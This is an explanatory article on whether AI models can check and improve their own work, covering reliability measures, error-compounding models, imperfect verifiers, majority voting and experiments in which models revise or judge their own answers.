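# Self-checking and self-improving AI models, and how fast they could make AI reliable and more capable

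## What self-checking and self-improvement mean, and what is claimed for them

Self-checking means that an AI model judges whether its own output is correct. Self-improvement means that an AI system makes a lasting change to itself that improves its performance. Researchers study the two together because current AI models can often do a task but fail at it too often for anyone to trust them with it. Some forecasters expect self-checking and self-improvement to fix this unreliability quickly and to lead to more capable systems sooner.

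A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) illustrates the weakness. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. No earlier model had finished it. A later version finished in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, but with so few attempts, much of the difference could be due to chance.

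Mythos Preview therefore has the capability to carry out this attack, since capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how often a system succeeds, over repeated attempts, at a task it is capable of. The reliability gap is the difference between what a system can sometimes do and what it does almost every time.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures keep capability and reliability apart. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds; pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

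pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time. Over three requests, it has a 97% chance of getting at least one right and a 34% chance of getting all three right. At Mythos Preview's original 30%, those chances are 66% and 3%. At 60%, they are 94% and 22%, so doubling the success rate of a single attempt multiplies the chance of three straight successes by eight. Even 60% is far from high reliability. A system needs to succeed 99.7% of the time to have a 95% chance of twenty successes in a row.

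Real test sets mix easy and hard tasks, so a model's average success rate doesn't show how many tasks it can complete every time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models twenty times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all twenty times. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model (one whose developer lets anyone download it), succeeded in 57.4% of single attempts but completed only 17.6% of the tasks every time. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so on nearly four in five tasks it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

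Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% success rate across 507 tasks. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded twenty times in a row on about three tasks in ten thousand, but it did so on close to half. Its failures therefore cluster in particular tasks, and an average success rate doesn't show which ones. Some of those failures may come from a lack of capability, which more consistent performance would not fix. On the coding tasks of *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fell two- to threefold when models had to succeed on all three attempts instead of at least one, but many models also struggled with roughly half the tasks across all three attempts, which points to a lack of capability.

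Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the word reliability more broadly, to cover consistency, robustness to small changes in the task, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm a failure does. They measure the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's probability of success at a task. An agent that always fails therefore gets the same top score, 1, as one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds half the time gets 0.

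Succeeding at least once in several attempts is useful only if something can identify the successful attempt. With a perfect check and unlimited free retries, a system that succeeds three times in ten could deliver a correct result practically every time. Much of the optimism about self-checking comes from this fact. Neither condition is easy to meet in ordinary work. An agent that has refunded the wrong customer cannot simply start again. Failures can also be hard to detect, as Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended cleanly, after actions that looked valid.

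### The methods and the measures

**Sampling several answers** means asking a model the same question several times and keeping every answer. The answers can differ because a language model picks each next word, or piece of a word, at random according to a set of probabilities. Some variation remains even without this randomness. Rabanser and colleagues turned the randomness off wherever the model allowed it, ran every task five times, and still found low consistency in all the models. They point to tiny numerical differences in how busy servers carry out the computation.

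In **reinforcement learning**, the model attempts many tasks, something scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, an automatic test can often supply the score. Salvaggio's sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) credits this method with a number of the past year's gains, particularly in those two fields.

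**An external check** is a test of correctness that does not rely on the model's judgement, such as running code or a proof checker. For example, in MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks, the model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, holds back about a third of the tests to stop models from storing a list of right answers. Its *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that the same job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which is still a failure under the requirement to pass every test. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, another figure that counts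 a Program as solved after a single success.

Even a good external check covers only what it tests. The share of wrong outputs that a check accepts is its false acceptance rate, which matters both for test suites and for a model's judgement of its own work.

A **harness** is the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. Researchers use the word "agent" for a model that works in a loop inside a harness. Epoch's harness for MirrorCode is simple. It lets the model type commands, edit files, run the visible tests, and compress its record of earlier work when it grows too long.

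**The time horizon** is a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. It is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. A system with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. Its 80% horizon is shorter, and the difference between the two roughly indicates the reliability gap. The difference is only a rough guide because a system can score 50% by solving half the tasks every time or by solving every task half the time.

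**The Epoch Capabilities Index** combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* recommends it for studying trends because, unlike many single benchmarks, it does not hit a ceiling. But Rabanser and colleagues complain that benchmarks typically report average success from one run, so the index probably tracks capability more closely than reliability.

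### Four activities that share a name

Writers use "self-improvement" for at least four activities, and a result about one of them often turns up as evidence for another.

| Activity | What it changes | What remains after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one answer | That answer, if the model then revises it (self-correction) | Nothing |
| Choosing among several answers | Which answer the user receives | Nothing |
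| Changing the model's weights or its harness | How the system behaves | An altered system |
| Helping to build a successor | The next system | A new system |

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and count all four as forms of self-improvement, including the revision of a single output. They note that a revised output does not last beyond the episode that produced it. A model that corrects an error but keeps no trace of the correction can make the same error again. The narrower meaning, which covers only lasting changes, is more useful for forecasting because only those changes can contribute to later improvements.

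*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes lasting changes to a model's weights as slower but more stable, with gains that carry over to many tasks. Lasting changes to the harness are usually faster and easier to undo.

Recursive self-improvement is narrower still, because the improved system must also be better at making the next improvement. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) already excluded systems that perform better without becoming better at improving themselves. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) applies a practical test to each published claim by checking whether the thing that changed includes the system running the improvement loop. An agent that spends a week speeding up somebody else's database would fail this test, because it has improved the database and not the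 system running the loop.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the self-improvement loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automatic tests and computing equipment, provided that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for further gains. It does not require a single program to rewrite its own code. More AI participation in research does not by itself demonstrate such a loop. Some companies apply the term to any feedback from AI into model improvement, and others only to a fully autonomous process, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*

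### Where the idea comes from

The classic argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good and is usually dated to 1965. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument starts from a machine that already outdoes people, so it doesn't cover how to get there from systems that fail seven times in ten. It also doesn't estimate how fast the improvement would happen.

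Later researchers who tried to turn the idea into working programs had to find a way to decide whether a change was an improvement. Ren and colleagues describe two attempts. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but its success depended heavily on a human user who threw out the bad ones. Relying on a human judge limits how far a system can run on its own. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its code only after proving mathematically that the change was worth making, but such proofs are rarely available in practice.

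The hope that a model could do the judging itself draws on another old observation, that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking a completed grid takes a minute. Computer scientists made this observation precise in the early 1970s by asking whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most suspect the answer is no, but nobody has proved it. Many practical tasks also lack clear rules to check an answer against, so judging whether a research plan is any good, for example, can take as long as writing it.

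### The forecasting claim, step by step

The case for a rapid gain in reliability joins these ideas into a chain. Different kinds of evidence bear on each step.

1. *Many failures are errors that the model could catch.* Records of failed attempts bear on this, and so do experiments in which models review their own answers. In the tests by Li and colleagues, 96% of Claude Opus 5's failures fell into a class where the agent did not recover from a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. Signs of trouble were often in front of it, which is encouraging, although the authors do not treat these classes as causes.

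2. *Catching an error costs less than avoiding it.* This is a matter for theory and for experiments that count the computation spent. It is doubtful as a general rule: Chen and colleagues report that models without outside feedback largely fail to correct their own reasoning, and can make their answers worse.

3. *Caught errors can serve as training material.* Training experiments test this. Li and colleagues used their external checks to score attempts in reinforcement learning, and raised Qwen3.8-27B from 51.7% to 60.8% on single attempts. How far such gains can go is unclear. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a model's at-least-once score neither predicts nor limits what it will achieve after training.

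4. *Better models speed up the research that produces the next models.* The evidence here consists of records and surveys from inside AI companies, together with economic models of research. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, told the Los Angeles Times that development gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI works so much more quickly than people.

5. *The reliability gap therefore closes faster than past trends suggest.* Repeated tests over several years can show whether this has begun, and forecasts extend it into the future. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability over 24 months of model releases.

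If the first three steps in the chain hold and the fourth does not, reliability still improves, but only at the ordinary pace of training. If research speeds up while models remain bad at checking their own work, capability could get further ahead of reliability.

The first three steps depend on the quality of the check, and the fourth partly does too, because researchers must also tell good results from bad. Chen and colleagues write that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". They rank these signals from formal proof checkers, the strongest, down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work, and observe that stronger signals go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a model can generate endless candidate changes, but that generating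 them does not provide a standard for deciding which are improvements.

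## Theory: how errors add up and what an imperfect check can do

An agent that is right at almost every step can still fail at almost every long task. Suppose a task has n steps, all of them have to be right, and the model gets each one right with probability p, however the other steps went. Its chance of completing the task is then

success = pⁿ.

If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes all k steps with probability p^k. This is the formula for pass^k, with the steps of one task in place of repeated attempts. With p = 0.9, a model completes a ten-step task 35% of the time and a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time.

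The same arithmetic makes small improvements in p valuable once p is high. A model can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with an overall success rate of s. For a 50% success rate, that is about 69 steps when p = 0.99 and about 693 when p = 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues from this that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. A rise from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

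The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout the task, that errors are independent, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Real agents may break all three assumptions, and how they do so determines how much a check can help.

### The half-life model

Most real tasks do not come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, got around this by measuring tasks in human time. Using METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If T is its 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

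success = 2^(−t/T).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

The model also fixes the ratios between time horizons. The horizon at success rate q is ln(q)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, or about 0.32 times for 80% and 0.0145 times for 99%. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides the horizon by about ten. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about three and a half minutes.

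Ord converted these ratios into delays using METR's finding that time horizons doubled every seven months. At that pace, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes roughly two more years. If the failure rate is constant, faster doubling shortens these delays in proportion but leaves the ratios unchanged, so the 80% horizon never catches up with the 50% horizon.

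Ord took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents rarely recover from early mistakes. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded less than 1% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. This may be because people are better than agents at correcting mistakes, but the human results also combine people of different skill, which alone could produce the same pattern.

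### Whether the failure rate is constant

METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), already hinted at a departure from the model, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons instead of about three times. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had persuaded him that a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how machines and patients fail over time, described the agents better:

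success = exp(−(t/c)ᵏ).

Here c sets the overall level of failure, and k determines how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. The rate falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. With k = 1, the curve is the half-life model. Estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6 and changed little from older models to newer ones. The estimate for people was 0.37.

A falling failure rate sounds like good news, but for a given 50% horizon it makes short tasks less reliable, because more of the failures come early. For an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours, the two formulas give these horizons:

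| Success rate | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 77 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99% | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds |

The falling rate helps on longer tasks. At eight hours, the agent would succeed 35% of the time instead of 25%.

Little of this is certain at the high success rates that matter most for reliability. METR's preferred curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

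The average failure rate can also appear to fall with task length even when the rate is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. It completes 72% of one-hour tasks. If a single constant rate applied to everything, it would complete about 4% of ten-hour tasks, but it completes 25%, almost all of them from the easier half.

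Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a log-logistic or Weibull curve of success against task length cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within tasks, however precisely the curve is measured. A shallow enough curve fits a falling, constant or rising rate equally well.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate stays constant, falls or rises as it works. Two runs of a one-hour task cover the first hour of work twice, while one run of a two-hour task covers a first hour and a second. If the failure rate is constant, an agent should succeed twice in a row at one-hour tasks as often as it succeeds once at two-hour tasks. If the rate falls over time, the agent should complete the two-hour task more often than the pair of one-hour tasks, and if the rate rises, less often.

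Zhao made this comparison with METR's public records of individual runs and found no evidence that failure rates fall within tasks. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, the estimates suggested a rising rate. The results from the newer release were less clear. Nine of ten strong models showed a rising rate in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks whose length was measured by timing people.

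Even the stronger result has two possible explanations. Errors may pile up as an agent works, or the difficulty of tasks for AI may rise faster than the time they take people. METR's data can't be used to tell which is right because they don't include the same task at several lengths. The test also assumes that longer tasks are otherwise the same kind of task as shorter ones.

The time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, and rose steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Tasks of the same length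 also vary greatly in difficulty. Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* allows for this variation, and Zhao reports that doing so changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

Tests that score every step don't rely on human time. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), models received an explicit procedure for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, and had to list the moves. Their accuracy fell with the number of moves as it would if small random errors accumulated. Simple compounding should work best on a puzzle like this, because its steps are unusually alike.

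On more varied tasks, success falls faster than independent errors would predict for some models, but not for the average of the ten models tested. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares pⁿ with results from 23,392 attempts and concludes that success falls faster than predicted. Qwen3 30B, for example, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33% on tasks four times as long, but it managed 22%. The ten-model average, however, was 76.3% on short tasks, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. Compounding the short-task average would have given about 34% on the long tasks.

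### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues looked for a cause of rising failure rates in an experiment where length was almost the only difficulty. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't have to plan or use outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group they tested, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

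Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier answers that the model could see, varying how many were wrong. With a fully correct record, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the worse they did. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A language model learns in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

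Larger models coped better with long records but were just as prone to this effect. Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write out their working before they answer, did not show it. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because the training rewards success at the task instead of a likely continuation, or because these models work out each turn afresh, since their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. In ordinary models, deleting the earlier record reduced the effect, and asking them to check their answers did not fully remove it.

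Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Even the large DeepSeek-V3 could not add up more than six numbers at 80% accuracy without it, while two 2025 models that used it, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 2,176 and 432. The result shows that training can remove one source of accumulating error, but the task is artificial, and each turn had a single right answer that the model could compute without relying on its earlier work.

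Many tasks require the model to carry its earlier work forward. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records in a row with its reasoning mode off, and scored separate parts of each answer. The model kept a running count without error for 8,000 steps. Over the same steps, its error rate at recognising repeated records rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because later records could repeat ones from much further back. An agent's failure rate can therefore stay constant on one part of a job while rising on another.

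Serval then changed the count in one of the model's earlier answers by ten. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. The reminder came from a program that knew the right answer, so this shows the value of an external check, not of self-checking.

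Practical work shows signs of the same problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding agent, built on the much older GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Some of that difference may arise because edits fail more often in difficult code. The paper also describes a simple model in which an error remains until the agent either repairs it or fails because of it. In this model, long-run success depends mainly on how quickly the agent finds and repairs errors.

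Suppose an agent makes an error at 1% of steps. If every error is fatal, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. If it repairs four in five errors before they do damage, the rate of fatal errors drops to 0.2% per step and it completes the task about 82% of the time.

### What an imperfect check adds

Repair depends on noticing the error, and no practical check notices every one. Suppose a model attempts a step, a check accepts or rejects the output, and the system tries again until the check accepts something. Let a be the probability that the check accepts a right output, and b its false acceptance rate. Each attempt then has three possible results. The check accepts a right output with probability pa, accepts a wrong one with probability (1 − p)b, or rejects the output and the system tries again. If every new attempt has the same probabilities, independently of the attempts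 before it, then

share correct = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

and the expected number of attempts is 1 / (pa + (1 − p)b).

A model with p = 0.9 completes the 50-step task 0.5% of the time. If a check accepts 95% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones, and the model retries each rejected step, then 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.01), or 98.8%, of accepted steps are right. The chance that all 50 are right rises to about 56%, more than a hundred times the chance without the check. The model needs only 1.16 attempts per step on average, or about 58 for the whole task, plus a run of the check for each attempt.

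A check multiplies the odds that an accepted output is right by a/b, where a is the share of right outputs it accepts and b is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. Here a/b is 9.5, so the odds at each step rise from 9:1 to 85.5:1. When a equals b, the check only causes extra attempts, even if it accepts 95% of right outputs. If attempts use few resources and do no harm, the false acceptance rate b usually matters more than a, because rejecting a right output only leads to another attempt.

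The check multiplies the odds that a result is right, so the results it accepts are less reliable when the model is usually wrong. A system that succeeds at a whole task three times in ten, like Claude Mythos Preview in AISI's network attack, would need an average of 2.8 attempts to get a result accepted, and 20% of accepted results would still be wrong.

The timing of the check matters for the same reason. If the system checks the 50-step task only at the end, each run has a 0.5% chance of being right. The system then needs almost ten complete runs on average before the check accepts one, and the accepted result is right less than 5% of the time. Checking every step takes about an eighth of the work and succeeds 56% of the time. But it requires a way to recognise a right step before the final result is known, which many tasks do not offer.

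### Errors that go together

The gain in this example depends on independence, which is doubtful when a model checks its own work. If the model made a mistake because it lacked some knowledge, it may miss the mistake for the same reason. Suppose 30% of the model's errors are blind spots that its check always accepts, and the check still catches 90% of the rest. The check then accepts 37% of all errors instead of 10%, the share of right steps falls to 95.9%, and the chance of completing all 50 steps falls from 56% to about 12%.

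Errors that tend to occur together are called correlated errors, and more checking of the same kind does little against them. If two independent checks each had the original rates and the system required both to accept, it would complete the 50-step task 94% of the time. With two checks that share the same blind spots, it would complete the task only 16% of the time, or 19% if the checks made no mistakes outside those blind spots. To do better, the system needs a check that fails on different outputs, such as a test that runs the code or a reviewer with different information.

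Attempts at the same step can also be correlated. Suppose the model's 90% success rate comes from nine steps in ten that it always gets right and one in ten that it always gets wrong. Retrying a step it always gets wrong only produces more wrong outputs until the check accepts one, which takes ten attempts on average. The whole task still succeeds only 0.5% of the time. The check would be far more useful here for deciding when to ask for help. If the system stopped and asked after two rejections in a row, it would stop at 81% of the steps it always gets wrong and only 0.25% of the others.

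Real agents probably lie between these extremes. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian examined METR's data and found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. As in the tests by Li and colleagues, failures cluster in particular tasks, so retrying a failed task is less likely to work than the average success rate suggests.

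### Voting and the million-step experiment

Voting can remove errors without a separate check. The system asks the model for the same step several times and takes the answer that comes up most. One version continues until an answer is d votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, where all wrong answers are identical, the probability that the right answer wins is

pᵈ / (pᵈ + (1 − p)ᵈ).

Requiring a lead of d votes therefore raises the odds of a right answer to the power d, whereas a check multiplies them. With p = 0.9 and a lead of three votes, the odds at each step rise from 9:1 to 729:1, and the 50-step task succeeds about 93% of the time, using fewer than four samples per step on average. Below p = 0.5, voting can reduce accuracy. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a right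 answer from 40% to 23%.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A single model given the whole puzzle usually fails with more than five or six disks. The researchers instead made every move a separate request. Each request gave the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The system went on only when one answer had a three-vote lead, and it completed the puzzle without an error.

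The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, because it had the lowest expected cost among the commercial models they compared. At an error rate of one in a thousand, close to the experiment's rate, a single attempt at a million moves has practically no chance of being error-free. If errors are independent, requiring a two-vote lead would give a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a three-vote lead 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the expected cost rises little faster than the length of the task.

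Voting depends on that independence, so Meyerson and colleagues started each request without the earlier conversation, which kept the model from seeing its past mistakes and continuing the pattern. They also discarded badly formatted answers and any longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words). Very long answers were wrong around 10% of the time, and both faults often meant that the model had gone wrong in a way it might repeat. Without this filter, the first two votes on a move were both wrong far more often than they would have been by chance. Even with the filter, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

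The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Every step is small, and the position of the disks contains all the information the model needs. Each position has one correct next move under the given strategy, so a program can count votes by looking for identical answers. The error rate also hardly changed as the puzzle got longer.

Step size is particularly important. If each vote covered several moves, whole sequences would have to match, and the compute needed would grow exponentially with the number of moves per vote. This may partly explain why Sinha and colleagues got only marginal gains from majority voting when a model had to add up many numbers before giving one answer.

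A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers supplied the plan and divided it into steps, so their experiment tests whether a model can carry out a known plan without error. They also tried having models divide up the problem themselves, and report promising first results on multiplying large numbers. In most office or research work, choosing the steps is a large part of the job, two good answers may not look alike, and voting on how to carry out the plan would not catch a mistake in the plan itself.

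## Experiments on models checking their answers without further training

Researchers test self-checking mainly by asking a model to revise its answer, judge whether its answer is right, or pick the best of several answers. The model's weights don't change, so any gain must come from the instructions or from extra computation. Each test measures something different and needs its own baseline.

Revision experiments compare accuracy before and after a model reviews its work. Suppose a share p of first answers is right, and the review repairs a share r of the wrong answers but spoils a share d of the right ones. Then

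change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pd.

A model that answers 90% of questions correctly, then corrects half of its wrong answers and changes 6% of its right answers to wrong ones, ends up slightly less accurate. The change in accuracy doesn't show whether the model failed to notice its errors or noticed them and failed to fix them. One round of revision takes about three calls to the model, so a fair baseline is a majority vote over three separate answers.

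Judging experiments test only whether the model notices errors. The model accepts or rejects a finished answer, and the researchers count how many right and wrong answers it accepts. A natural baseline is the probability the model assigned to its answer when generating it, which requires no second request.

Experiments in which a model picks the best of its own answers measure how much it can gain from repeated sampling without outside help. A random pick among k samples is as accurate on average as a single attempt, while a perfect pick reaches pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of the k samples is correct. The baseline is a majority vote, which should include as many extra samples as could be generated with the compute needed for checking.

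### Revising an answer

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the field's most cited negative results. Four models answered questions, reviewed their answers, and answered again, and none of them improved. After two rounds of review, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on grade-school maths problems, and from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on the maths problems, but it answered only 200 of them, so the drop amounts to 13 problems. In maths, GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

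Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, which Huang and colleagues traced to flaws in the experiments. Some had used the answer key to stop the review once the answer was right, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy in maths rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

Other gains disappeared when the baseline used the same number of responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers over two rounds scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate responses scored 88.2%. In a constrained writing task, the review instruction included details missing from the original first instruction. When the researchers added those details to the first instruction, the model scored 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after it.

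In most experiments from 2026, revision made little difference. In *SIEVE*, Kim tested six models with 2 to 31 billion parameters on the same set of grade-school problems. None gained from checking its own answers, and the only clear losses were among the smaller models, such as Qwen3.5-4B, which lost 15.5 percentage points.

Some apparent changes in accuracy come from grading rather than reasoning. A grading program has to find the final answer in the model's text, and it marks a response wrong if it can't find one. If the first response reaches its length limit before stating an answer and the second states the correct one, measured accuracy rises even though the model may not have changed its conclusion. Revision can also look harmful if the program finds the answer in the first response but misses it in the second.

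Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated these cases from real changes of answer in 29 combinations of model and task. Among models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, real changes had almost no net effect. In the two smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, they were more common and often harmful. They also ran a smaller test on two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Revision appeared to raise these models' accuracy by as much as 27.5 points, but none of that gain came from cases where the program could read both answers.

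To test this explanation, Chen, Qu and Wang forced models to state a readable answer from the reasoning they had already written. This typically closed 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of revision and the effect of real changes. The rest could include some genuine correction.

### Judging an answer

Experiments in which models judge answers suggest that they often miss errors, although this depends heavily on the task. An inability to fix the errors they find may therefore not be the only reason revision fails.

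*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the same model judged whether the answer was true or false, and the probability it gave to "true" served as a confidence score. The two baselines used the log probabilities the model had already computed for the words of each option, either averaged per word or summed over the whole option.

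The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This chance is 0.5 if the scores are useless and 1 if they are perfect.

| Model and type of question | Average probability | Self-check | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, school science | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| Phi-2, school science | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 |
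| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, school science | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 |
| Qwen-7B, common misconceptions | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, common misconceptions | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, common misconceptions | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |

Self-checking worked well for Qwen-7B on science questions. When at most 10% of the answers it gave could be wrong, the model could answer 46% of the questions using the self-check, compared with 33% using total probability and less than 1% using average probability. On questions that invite common misconceptions, it could answer less than 1% using the self-check and 12% using total probability under the same limit. TinyLlama's self-check was misleading on those questions because the model was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

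The total-probability method chooses its own answers as well as scoring its confidence in them, so some of its advantage may come from better answers instead of better confidence scores. The models also had to give their verdict in a single word, which may have especially disadvantaged the DeepSeek model because it had been trained to reason in writing first.

Self-checking worked much worse on questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models answer questions from five datasets and then judge their own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. The paper's averages suggest that they accepted only a little over 80% of their right answers, so acceptance was weak evidence that an answer was correct.

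The models then used their own verdicts as feedback over five turns. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers ended up still wrong but approved by the model. The models corrected at most 6% of them. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

### Picking the best of several answers

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Jain compared how often a model finds a right answer with how often it recognises one. The model produced eight solutions to each of 86 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), then chose one by its own judgement. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a program can grade them exactly.

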